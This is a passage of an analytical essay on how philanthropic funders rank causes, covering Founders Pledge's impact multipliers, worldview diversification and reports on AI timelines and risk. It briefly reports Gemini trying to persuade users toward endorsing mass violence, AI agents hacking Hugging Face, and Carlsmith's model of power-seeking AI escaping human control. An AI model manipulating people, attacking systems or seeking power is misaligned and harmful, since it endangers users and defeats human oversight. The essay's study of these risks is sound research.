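AI safety also has few well-tested interventions, but the group has not extended this approach to it. In October 2023, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023). The questioner thought new organizations would be especially useful because far more talented people wanted to work on AI safety than there were jobs for them.

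Joey Savoie, who then led Charity Entrepreneurship, replied that the group did not expect to work on AI, whatever funding was available, and had already turned down many offers of money to do so. He also pointed to several other organizations that had tried to start new AI projects, including Rethink Priorities.

Another commenter suspected that the real reason was doubt about whether AI safety is important. Savoie answered that none of the staff, himself included, considered AI the top cause. He said their reasons varied but were mostly close to "epistemic scepticism," presumably meaning doubt that anyone can know enough about such a risk to act on it well. The commenter fairly objected that a cause can be important without being the top one. Savoie's answer explains why the group works on other causes, but it gives no estimate of the risk or of how likely AI safety work is to help.

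This answer fits Savoie's general view of evidence. He is willing to take risks but distrusts expected value models, particularly when other kinds of evidence conflict with them, because he thinks effects usually turn out smaller as people learn more. Someone with that view will heavily discount the case for AI safety, which rests on a very large number of people and a very uncertain chance of helping them.

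The team chose its four causes before it scored any ideas, and AI was not one of them, so the weighted factor model did not itself reject AI safety. AI safety charities would probably have done badly on the questions about randomized trials and monthly progress, though some would have done better than others. A fellowship that trains people for AI policy jobs, for example, can at least count how many get one. Training for Good, a charity that the group launched without a focus on AI, later ran fellowships of this kind.

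Samantha Kagel succeeded Savoie on December 1, 2025, according to Ambitious Impact (2025), and the group has kept its choice of causes. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Recommendations 2026* shows that the group looked into disability, well-being and family planning for its September 2026 program. Its plans for the second half of 2027 cover health systems, livelihoods and economic growth. Founders who want to start an AI safety organization have had to seek help elsewhere, for example from Catalyze Impact, which began helping new AI safety research groups in 2023.

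## Founders Pledge's impact multipliers

Many of the entrepreneurs Founders Pledge advises want to give to climate charities. The grants its climate team favors mostly pay for advocacy, whose results nobody can count the way a malaria charity counts bednets. The team therefore compares grants by their *impact multipliers*, which are features of a funding opportunity expected to scale its impact up or down by some factor. Founders Pledge multiplies these factors together, whereas Charity Entrepreneurship added its scores.

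Founders Pledge illustrated impact multipliers in May 2023 with global health. Helping the world's poorest people, rather than poor people in a rich country, is generally thought to multiply a gift's impact by at least 100. Moving from GiveDirectly, which gives people cash, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, multiplies it by about 10. A donor who gives to an ordinary charity for the world's poorest people therefore does about ten times as much good as one who gives to an excellent charity for poor people in a rich country.

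### Uncertain by a factor of 3,000

Solar power shows why the climate team does not simply measure the carbon dioxide that each dollar avoids. In the early 2000s, subsidies for solar panels looked like one of the most expensive ways to cut emissions, but they helped make panels cheap worldwide. Germany did the most to lower the price, but over 95 percent of the resulting cuts in emissions will happen in other countries.

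Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, followed a typical advocacy grant through four steps and guessed how uncertain each one is:

- The chance that nobody else would have paid for the work might be 20 percent or 60 percent, a factor of 3.
- The effect of the advocacy on policy is uncertain by a factor of at least 10.
- The effect of the policy at home is uncertain by another factor of 10.
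- The spread of that effect to other countries and later decades is uncertain by a factor of 10 again.

Multiplying the four factors gives 3,000. If the grant avoids one ton of carbon dioxide when everything goes badly, it avoids 3,000 tons when everything goes well. Researchers can't run a trial on the next thirty years of energy policy to narrow this range.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out a mistake in the multiplication. Ackva and colleagues had multiplied the ranges because they considered the four uncertainties independent, but ranges multiply in full only when the steps are perfectly correlated, so that a grant that is lucky at one step is lucky at all of them. If the steps are independent and each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the chance of landing in the top 5 percent at all four is one in 160,000. For independent steps with bell-shaped uncertainty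 on a logarithmic scale, the commenter calculated a combined range of about 63.

Johannes Ackva, who manages the climate fund, accepted the correction but replied that a range of this size is still too wide to tell whether a grant meets a fixed standard, and that real cases have seven or more uncertainties. Even by the commenter's formula, seven independent factors of 10 give a range of about 440.

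### What cancels in a ratio

A donor choosing between two grants needs to know only which one does more good. If the impact of each grant is a product of factors, a₁ × a₂ × a₃ and so on for grant A and b₁ × b₂ × b₃ for grant B, then:

impact of B / impact of A = (b₁ / a₁) × (b₂ / a₂) × (b₃ / a₃) × …

Suppose one charity promotes meat substitutes and another promotes cleaner cement, and both do it by lobbying. Nobody knows whether lobbying multiplies the effect of a dollar by five or by twenty. But if the multiplier is the same for both charities, the ratio between their multipliers is 1 either way, and a donor comparing them can ignore it. Ackva and colleagues' central claim is that people can be very unsure what either grant will achieve and still have good reason to think one is better.

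The uncertainty cancels only if the two charities share the same true value, not just the same range. Two lobbying campaigns may both have a range of 5 to 20, but one can turn out to be a 5 and the other a 20. How much cancels depends on ρ, the correlation between the two grants' impacts on a logarithmic scale. If each grant's impact has a range of r, the ratio of their impacts has a range of r to the power √(2(1 − ρ)). The table applies this formula to a single factor of 10 and to the whole four-step chain.

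| Correlation between the two grants | Range of the ratio, one factor of 10 | Range of the ratio, whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 350 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, comparing the two grants is as uncertain as judging one of them alone. At lower correlations, the comparison is more uncertain because the donor has two sources of error instead of one. The method therefore needs very similar options. A campaign in Washington and one in Brussels both depend on how easily lobbyists can move politicians, but a surprising American election would mainly affect the Washington campaign.

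This does little to help the donor with the million dollars choose between bednets and climate lobbying, because the two share few uncertainties that could cancel out. Founders Pledge does not claim otherwise, since its climate team takes a donor's interest in climate as given and looks for the best climate grants.

### Carbon removal against geothermal

Ackva and colleagues demonstrated the method by comparing two invented organizations on seven factors. Organization A campaigns in Europe for direct air capture, which uses machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air. In the United States, Organization B supports super hot rock geothermal energy, which would generate power from very hot rock underground.

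| Factor | A: carbon removal, Europe | B: geothermal, United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Multiplies money by 5 to 20 | The same | Cancels |
| Theory of change | Speeding up innovation | The same | Cancels |
| Technology | Direct air capture | Super hot rock geothermal | Favors B in over 90% of simulations |
| Region | High capacity for innovation | Similar, less certain | About even |
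| Robustness across futures | 20th to 40th percentile | 60th to 80th percentile | Favors B |
| Organizational strength | Similar, slightly less certain | Similar | About even |
| Additionality | Slightly lower | Slightly higher, less certain | Slightly favors B |

For the technology factor, the team modeled how lobbying might eventually cut emissions. Lobbying brings in government money, which makes a technology cheaper, and people then install more of it. The model compares emissions with and without the lobbying. The estimated cost of avoiding a ton of emissions varied more for geothermal than for direct air capture. A few geothermal simulations gave a very high cost, but most clustered at the low end.

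To compare regions, the team updated a 2021 index of countries' capacity for clean-energy innovation. The United States and the European Union scored about the same, but the range for the United States was wider because its policies change more when the government changes.

*Robustness* is how well a solution still works if other things go wrong in the world. It matters because each extra ton of carbon dioxide does more harm in a hotter world. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a mild future, in which a ton does one unit of damage, and a 20 percent chance of a severe one, in which it does five. One project avoids 10 tons in the mild future and none in the severe one. Another avoids 4 tons in the mild future and 10 in the severe one. On average, the first avoids more carbon dioxide (8 tons against 5.2), but the second prevents more damage (13.2 units against 8). The team thought direct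 air capture resembled the first project, because it is expensive and needs countries to cooperate. Geothermal plants resemble the second, since they would be most useful if wind and solar power ran into limits.

The team calculated totals by drawing a value for every factor and multiplying the values together, thousands of times. Organization A averaged 3.7 and organization B averaged 123. Ackva and colleagues call this a difference of about 40 times, though 123 divided by 3.7 is about 33. Organization B did better in 91 percent of the simulations.

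They present this as a strong conclusion built from many weak pieces of evidence. The example does little to show that, because the technology factor alone favored geothermal in over 90 percent of simulations. Technology also seems to account for most of the gap between the averages. If the robustness percentiles are simple multipliers of about 0.3 and 0.7, they explain a factor of 2.3. That leaves a factor of about 14, and technology is the only other row of the table that shows more than a slight difference. A donor who doubts the technology model therefore has reason to doubt the 91 percent figure.

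The same commenter objected to using the share of simulations won. Suppose grant X always does 2 units of good, while grant Y does 1 unit nine times out of ten and 100 units the tenth time. X wins 90 percent of the time, but Y does 10.9 units on average, more than five times as much. Averaging the ratio also misleads. The average of X divided by Y is 1.8 and the average of Y divided by X is 5.5, so each grant appears to beat the other. The commenter advised dividing one average by the other, which is the right measure for anyone who wants to maximize expected value. Ackva answered that the 91 percent figure was meant to show how much a person can know despite the uncertainty. In the worked example both measures favor geothermal, so the choice between them did not change the result.

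### How the multiplication can go wrong

Wiblin's warning about counting one fact three times applies more strongly here. Founders Pledge asks separately how much has already been tried, whether another funder would pay, and whether another organization would do similar work. In a crowded field, all three answers will be discouraging for much the same reason. If crowding halves the value of a grant, but a researcher halves each of the three factors, the estimate falls to an eighth of the original value instead of half.

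Multiplying the averages of correlated factors causes a related error, even when each average is correct. Suppose two multipliers are each equally likely to be 1 or 9. Their product averages 25 if they are independent, 41 if they always move together, and 9 if they always move in opposite directions. The team's software can account for correlations, which the team gave as one reason for building it. But a model with 20 factors has 190 pairs, and somebody has to guess the correlation for most of them.

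Several of the ranges are also guesses, and the team called its figures for robustness preliminary. The range of 5 to 20 for advocacy didn't affect the worked example because it canceled out. It would matter a lot if the donor were comparing lobbying with a project that cuts emissions directly, because the direct project would have a disadvantage of about twelve times before anyone evaluated it.

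Omitting a factor can distort a comparison as much as getting one wrong. Founders Pledge recognizes this and lists seven considerations as the minimum for any real grant, but the worked example omits three of them: how much has already been tried, what other organizations are doing, and whether existing policy would have avoided the emissions anyway. If these three together counted 33 times more heavily against geothermal, the two organizations would be level. Omitting adaptation, which the commenter asked about, does not affect the comparison. Adaptation, such as people buying air conditioners, lowers the damage from every ton, so it lowers the value of both organizations' work by the same proportion. It would matter to a donor choosing between climate and bednets.

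The team may never find out whether it was right, which is the hardest fault to fix. The effects take decades, and according to Ackva and colleagues, the most successful advocacy often leaves no public record because politicians adopt the idea as their own. Outsiders have also had little to check. In May 2023, Founders Pledge admitted to a backlog in publishing its grant evaluations, although it was planning to allocate $15 million to $30 million in the following months. By 2025 its climate investments had reached about $40 million a year, according to its *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025). The team could still test parts of the model sooner, for example by recording whether other funders paid for the projects it turned down.

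The method is more reliable as a guide to what to study next. An uncertainty that affects every option equally cancels out, so research on it cannot change the decision. The software looks for uncertainties that could change it. In a toy example from Founders Pledge, two charities do advocacy and a third does direct work. Suppose direct work has a multiplier of 1, while advocacy is equally likely to multiply impact by 10 or by 0.5. Advocacy averages 5.25, so the donor should back it, but learning its true multiplier is the most useful research because advocacy might be worse than direct work. Even so, a donor who knew the answer in advance would average 5.5, a gain of only about 5 percent. That could justify a researcher's salary on a budget of $20 million, but not on one of $200,000.

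### Nuclear war after the first strike

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, applied the method to nuclear war. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* looks for a *critical multiplier*, one of the few features that most sharply separate good options from bad ones. One candidate is the size of the war. If a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war between the United States and Russia would kill a billion, preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable, all else equal.

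All else is unlikely to be equal. If the terrorist attack is 100 times as likely, and a grant can reduce its probability by a proportion ten times as large, the multiplier falls from 10,000 to 10. Ruhl's conclusion that donors should concentrate on the great powers would still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

The size of a risk does not tell a donor what to fund. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so experts cannot test their theories about how one would start or spread, and they disagree on basic questions. Ruhl borrowed the climate team's principle of *robust diversification*, which means combining strategies that fail in different circumstances and favoring those that still work when things go badly. *Why we're entering a new nuclear age* compared the present situation to driving without seatbelts or airbags. Most donors try to prevent nuclear war, and hardly any pay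 for work "to the right of boom," meaning anything that would limit the damage after the first nuclear strike, such as ways to stop a small exchange from growing.

Ruhl searched a database of grants and found that this work got at most a thirtieth of philanthropic money for nuclear issues. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said he would be surprised if the share was that high. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ruhl put the field's expected total at about $32 million a year after its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, withdrew. A thirtieth of that is about $1 million. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, an extra dollar for the neglected work would do 29 times as much good as one for other nuclear work, provided that the two are equally valuable and tractable.

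Ruhl considered two objections to that proviso. Some funders think that any nuclear war would escalate whatever anyone did. He replied that nobody knows this, and that limiting a war might even be easier than preventing one. Others fear that planning for a limited war makes it look winnable, and so more likely. If the planning would halve the deaths in a war, though, it reduces expected deaths unless it at least doubles the chance of war. That is a generous margin, but it depends on the planning being that effective.

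A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued that past spending is a poor measure of neglect if governments would spend heavily on limiting a war once it began. The commenter granted that good plans may be hard to produce in a hurry, and was unsure which consideration mattered more. The case for planning ahead seems stronger for stopping escalation than for feeding survivors, because an exchange of missiles could be over in hours.

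This research led to a grant. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $400,000 for a project on how to end a nuclear war, after working out the proposal with the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, according to its *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*.

### Military AI

In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Ruhl (2022) had already applied similar reasoning to weapons that use AI. He argued that much of the danger is that such systems could make war between great powers, or nuclear war, more likely. He advised donors to focus on the few countries that matter most, rather than on treaties among many, and to fund *confidence-building measures*, steps that rivals take to reassure each other.

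Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* adds that these risks may be more tractable in policy circles than AI safety in general, because officials already see them as a national security issue. In the worked example's terms, military AI gets a higher multiplier for tractability and a multiplier for scale based on the size of a great-power war.

Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, by head of research Matt Lerner, revisited the 2022 report four years later. A forecast cited in the report, of an assassination by an autonomous weapon before 2025, did not come true. An estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing a person in war below $400 looks closer to coming true, since Ukrainian drones can apparently do it for about $1,000. Lerner was proud that the group had funded talks between American and Chinese experts on AI before the two countries'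 presidents agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. It is encouraging that the talks came first, but this does not show that they led to the agreement. One of the climate team's factors of 10 came from the same uncertain link between a grant and a policy.

### One fund that spends and one that waits

Founders Pledge has two funds for dangers of this size. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) described a fund to reduce risks from great-power war, nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, including AI weapons and far more capable future systems. Founders Pledge meant it to appeal to longtermists and to donors who care only about people alive now. In 2025 the fund made ten grants worth $1.68 million. Seven of them, worth $990,000, dealt mainly with AI, and most of these seven paid for unofficial talks between experts from rival or allied countries.

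Founders Pledge's choice of back-channel talks follows from its multipliers. According to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, all philanthropists together spend just $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States, and cooperation between great powers is a precondition for handling every other danger on the list. The spending figure is evidence that the talks are neglected, and it is easy to check. The claim about cooperation is much broader, and if it is wrong, so is a multiplier that applies to most of the portfolio.

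The Patient Philanthropy Fund, launched in 2021, invests its money until it could do the most good, which may be decades away. By the end of 2023 it had received £1.56 million. It earned 9 percent that year, and Founders Pledge calculated that the fund would grow about 69-fold in fifty years if that return continued, an assumption it called optimistic. At 5 percent a year, it would grow about 11-fold. Investment growth is also an impact multiplier, and one that donors will eventually be able to check.

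A donor who waits to give is betting that good opportunities will still exist later. One who expects the most dangerous period for AI to come within ten years gains little from fifty years of investment growth. Founders Pledge treats the two funds as complements, which makes sense for a donor who doesn't know when the danger will come. This resembles the advice to combine strategies that fail in different circumstances.

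### What Founders Pledge concluded about AI

Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the future report* (2019) put the risk of a global catastrophe this century at plausibly more than 1 in 100, and named biotechnology and advanced AI as the greatest threats. It called protecting civilization "a top priority" for donors who value future generations. Its five recommendations included the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which does technical safety research and trains researchers. CHAI (2019) announced the recommendation that June.

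For those recommendations, Founders Pledge relied on research by current and former staff of Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants. It now describes its independence as an asset because it can pay for work that the largest funders are too slow or politically constrained to support.

Tom Barnes wrote a much longer report on AI in 2024, after a period as an adviser inside the British government. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* summarizes his conclusions. He expected highly capable general AI within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. He thought companies were racing to build it without enough caution, and that governments lacked the staff and skill to restrain them. He recommended one organization for each of four kinds of work:

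- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for making the world better able to withstand shocks
- the Institute for Law and AI, for improving governments' capacity
- the Effective Institutions Project, for coordinating the major players
- FAR.AI, for technical safety research.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Sammy Martin, 2026) describes $1.16 million in grants to five AI projects. The research groups FAR.AI and Apart Research received $500,000 and $200,000, respectively, to develop tests of whether AI systems manipulate people. The tests were for the European Union's AI Office, whose power to enforce its rules on the most advanced systems was due to begin in August. Another $63,000 went to a public dashboard for comparing test results. Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organizations, received $301,600, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience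 received $100,000 to defend Britain's AI safety institutions from political neglect.

FAR.AI also had a result that a donor could check. It had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Few climate grants offer feedback that fast, although reducing manipulation by one model does not show that the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

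Martin's reasons for the grants are recognizable as multipliers. A regulator's legal powers give leverage to a small grant, the deadline makes the money urgent, and FAR.AI has a record of success. But he gave no figures for them, and Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists the fund's criteria for grants without weights or ranges.

In 2023 the climate team placed its own field between global health, where trials can measure results, and AI risk, where people are often unsure whether an intervention helps or harms. That uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about putting numbers on AI grants, because a multiplier is reliable only when the direction of the effect is known. Suppose a grant has a 55 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 45 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. It does 0.1 units of good on average, and a tenfold multiplier raises that to 1. If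 the chances are reversed, the same multiplier turns an expected harm of 0.1 units into 1 unit. Paying to test models for manipulation is safer than most AI work in this respect, because knowing the results seems unlikely to do much harm.

When Founders Pledge compares FAR.AI with Apart Research, it doesn't need to estimate how large the danger from AI is, because that affects the value of both in the same way. A member who compares either of them with a geothermal campaign does need that estimate. Founders Pledge has a separate fund for each cause and leaves the choice between causes to the member.

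## Research teams inside large funders

A foundation's staff, unlike the researchers at Founders Pledge, have to recommend a choice between causes. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had a fortune to give away but no cause in mind, and most people told them to focus on their passions. Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that this advice did not help them much. They turned to the researchers at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, who had to divide the money among causes concerned with children, hens and the distant future.

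### Dividing the money by worldview

A *worldview* is a set of moral and empirical assumptions, together with an attitude to risk, that a funder can use to evaluate its options. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, explained in *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) why the organization would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. Staff would then look for the best grants by each worldview's standards.

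Karnofsky began with the case against splitting money between helping people and helping animals. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. For someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the bednets. If a hen's year is worth a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if it is worth nothing, they do none. The two do equal good only if a hen's year is worth about a ten-thousandth of a person's, and Karnofsky thought the true value was unlikely to fall in so narrow a range. A funder who only wants to maximize expected value should apparently give all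 the money to one cause or the other.

His main reply was that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes like farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the first tenth of the money does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any of the others. Spending all the money on the best one would then do 10 units of good, while splitting it evenly would do 14.

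By the same arithmetic, the even split comes out worse once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. The hen figures differ by far more than that, so anyone who takes them literally cannot use this argument to defend bednets. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value. On balance, he tended to think that the plausible ones met this condition, though he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model.

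He also imagined people with different values agreeing on a rule before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that the rich person should fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose about half of the good they could have done according to their own values, and everyone else would gain far more than that.

This argument does not need a common unit of good, which is an advantage because the choice of unit can decide the answer. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a hen counts for a hundredth of a person or for a millionth. A person is worth about 200 hens if the donor averages the two values in human units, but about 500,000 hens if the donor averages them in hen units. The answers differ by a factor of 2,500 even though the donor's uncertainty is the same. Open Philanthropy described this difficulty in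 January 2018 and saw no clear principle for choosing between the two methods.

Karnofsky also had practical reasons for spreading money across causes. If a funder changes its mind about which cause matters most, staff who already know several fields can expand its giving there quickly. Spreading the money also makes it easier to tell whether the funder has good judgment. If each of ten causes has a 10 percent chance of a big success, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one, whereas a funder that backs only one such cause will probably have no big success and learn little. He did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100,000 a year, so the donor with the million dollars may do better to choose between causes.

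In 2018 the staff expected to recommend at least half of the money for improving the long-term future and about a tenth for "straightforward charity," mostly GiveWell's recommendations. They left the share for farm animals open. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current version of the policy, has four worldviews:

- global health and wellbeing
- global catastrophic risk
- scientific and technological progress
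- an "animal-inclusive" view that extends moral concern to other species.

The staff generally divide money according to how credible they find each worldview. They say they have no precise formula, and they accept that the result will not maximize impact by any single standard.

### What a fixed split can waste

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) showed that fixed yearly budgets can leave every worldview worse off. Suppose that in the first year the last dollar for health buys 2 units of health, and the last dollar for animals buys 10 units of animal welfare. In the second year, the figures are 4 and 5. A funder who moves a dollar from health to animals in the first year, and a dollar back in the second, gains 2 units of health and 5 of animal welfare, which is an improvement however the funder weighs animals against people.

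One solution is to allow trades between worldviews. Sempere objected that the terms would depend on which side bargained harder, and preferred to estimate how much progress in one cause is worth relative to progress in another. Sempere guessed that better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is small next to a fortune of tens of billions. But Sempere considered such estimates very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, so spending the money might not produce a usable estimate.

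The criticism is correct for rigid budgets. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan was looser, since it allowed trades between worldviews and let each worldview's budget carry over to a better year. These options would recover some of the loss, provided somebody notices when a trade is available.

Other critics objected to the split itself. Animals had received an average of 17 percent of Open Philanthropy's funding for near-term causes, and people on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how that could be right if the best animal campaigns did hundreds of times as much good as the best health programs. Without a procedure for converting credibility into a share of funding, it is hard to show whether 17 percent is right. Rethink Priorities later built a formal model for this conversion.

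### One bar for health and income

Coefficient Giving's staff use a single scale for work that improves human health and incomes. *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. The staff assume that a 1 percent raise does the same good at any income, so giving a dollar to someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 units. They value a year of healthy life at 100,000 units, about the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year.

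With these values, the staff can compare giving 100,000 people a one-year, 10 percent raise with preventing 1,000 cases of tuberculosis. Each raise is worth 50,000 × ln(1.1), or about 4,770 units, so together the raises are worth about 477 million units, or 4,770 years of healthy life. Preventing the tuberculosis does more good only if each case would take more than about 4.8 healthy years from the patient.

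A grant's return is its value in these units divided by its cost in dollars. The *bar* is the lowest return that the staff will normally accept. A bar of 2,000x means paying at most $50 for a healthy year. One team, for example, wanted $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. The staff multiplied together the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and get lead out of the paint on sale. They expected the project to save 23,000 years of healthy life, a return of about 6,500x.

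That result depends heavily on the value placed on a healthy year. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one, which is 25,000 to 500,000 units. At the bottom of that range, the scanner returns about 1,600x, below a bar of 2,000x.

The bar has moved a good deal in four years:

| Date | Bar | Most it pays for a healthy year | Main reasons for the change |
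|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $83 to $91 | |
| 2023 | Just over 2,000x | About $50 | Assets down by a third; more money for catastrophic risks; better health grants found |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $50 | Assets up again, partly offset by the better grants |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $100 | Much more giving expected in future |

The bar is an estimate of marginal cost-effectiveness, so it should fall when a funder expects to have more money. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced the latest cut to the bar, along with a commitment almost six times the original one for the year. The staff wanted their bar to match GiveWell's, because when two bars differ, a funder can do more good without spending more by moving money to where the bar is higher. They put their new bar at about 4.5 times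 the value of giving cash to very poor people, while GiveWell's was 6 times.

AI was a secondary reason for the increase. If powerful AI arrives soon and people handle it safely, it could make the world so much richer that health aid matters less later, which is a reason to buy more bednets now. A forecast about AI can therefore affect the malaria budget even though the two causes aren't measured on a common scale.

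In practice the bar is looser than a strict numerical cutoff. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, explained that about three-quarters of the following year's internal spending on global health and wellbeing came from budgets already promised to program officers. They expected some individual grants to fall below the bar and thought the bar would matter most in deciding whether to start a new program.

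### Three reports on AI

Open Philanthropy had its own researchers write long reports on when very capable AI systems will arrive, how likely they are to cause a catastrophe and how much warning there will be. How much to spend on AI depends partly on the answers.

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast when *transformative AI* would arrive, meaning AI that would raise the growth of the world economy from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford it.

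She estimated the amount of computation by comparison with biology. Her lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and her highest was the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She gave 65 percent of her weight to three estimates in between, which were for training a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain. According to Epoch AI, she gave the biological comparisons 90 percent in total and kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

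She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, training methods more efficient and budgets larger. The forecast is very sensitive to the speed of these three trends. For example, if a training run costs a million times too much and each trend halves the gap every two and a half years, together they shrink it eightfold in that time, and the run becomes affordable in about 17 years. If each trend halves the gap every year, the wait is under seven years.

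Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by about 2052. According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy had asked for the report, which was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computation used by brains or by evolution is a poor guide to how much engineers will need, because they may find a quite different design. In 2022 Cotra revised her median to about 2040.

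By her definition, transformative AI has not arrived as of late 2026, because the world economy is growing far more slowly than 20 percent a year. But AI has improved much faster than a median forecast of 2052 would suggest. In March 2026 Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that people who expected general AI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had. Every year he had half expected progress to slow, and it had not. That July, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

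Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. He split the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outdoes humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
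| Safe versions are much harder to make than tempting but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humans have permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying this many probabilities magnifies small disagreements about each one. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent. Open Philanthropy paid outside reviewers to give their own estimates, which ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 70 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10 percent in 2022.

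Progress since then mostly affects the top two rows. Companies already sell agents that can carry out hours of engineering work, and they are competing to build better ones. A reader who now treats both rows as certain gets a total of about 10 percent, without changing any opinion about whether AI is hard to make safe. People disagree most about the lower rows, which are much harder to check against events.

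Tom Davidson's 2023 report estimated the length of AI *takeoff*, which he measured as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the world's mental work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. His median estimate was about three years, with a one-in-four chance of less than a year. Takeoff is fast in his model because AI helps with the research that improves AI. For example, if full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective computing power as the 20 percent level, and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help raises that growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, takeoff lasts three.

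There are signs of this loop. Berger mentioned that Anthropic's coding agent had helped build another of the company's products, and that the length of software tasks AI can complete seemed to be growing faster than before. Neither observation shows how close the world is to Davidson's 20 percent mark, so his three-year estimate remains untested.

### From the reports to the grants

A short takeoff is a reason to fund preparations early, because there may be little time after the warning signs. An early date and a high risk strengthen the case for AI work in general. But none of the three reports estimated how much a grant would reduce the danger, and that figure was also the weakest guess in Cotton-Barratt and Dewey's calculator.

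Worldview diversification further weakened the link between research estimates and funding. A higher estimate of AI risk is a good reason to move money from pandemic work to AI work, since both belong to the same worldview. It is a weaker reason to take money from hen welfare, because that share depends on how credible the staff find a moral view about animals.

The funders' account suggests that the influence was gradual. Tuna was slow to feel the urgency of AI risk and told Stanford PACS that no single argument changed her mind. She watched the evidence of progress build up and trusted the colleagues who knew the subject best. The reports probably helped some of those colleagues form their views.

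The largest recent increase was in Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. According to Berger, better models had made safety experiments more tractable, so the field was short of money and people rather than useful ideas. The three reports had left out this kind of judgment about what extra money can do.

### Paying outsiders to disagree

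Two funders also offered prizes for showing that their views on AI were wrong. The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced the larger one in September 2022. Its staff estimated a 20 percent chance of general AI by 2043, and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if general AI arrived by 2070. Anyone who persuaded them to lower the second estimate below 3 percent or raise it above 75 percent could win $1.5 million. FTX collapsed that November, the staff resigned, and the fund never judged the contest.

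Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, awarding $225,000 across six essays. An essay could win by clarifying the judges' thinking, even if it did not change their probability estimates. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing that interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years. People who expect to be dead or much richer soon have less reason to save, which would push rates up. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is not evidence that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable and slip out of control.

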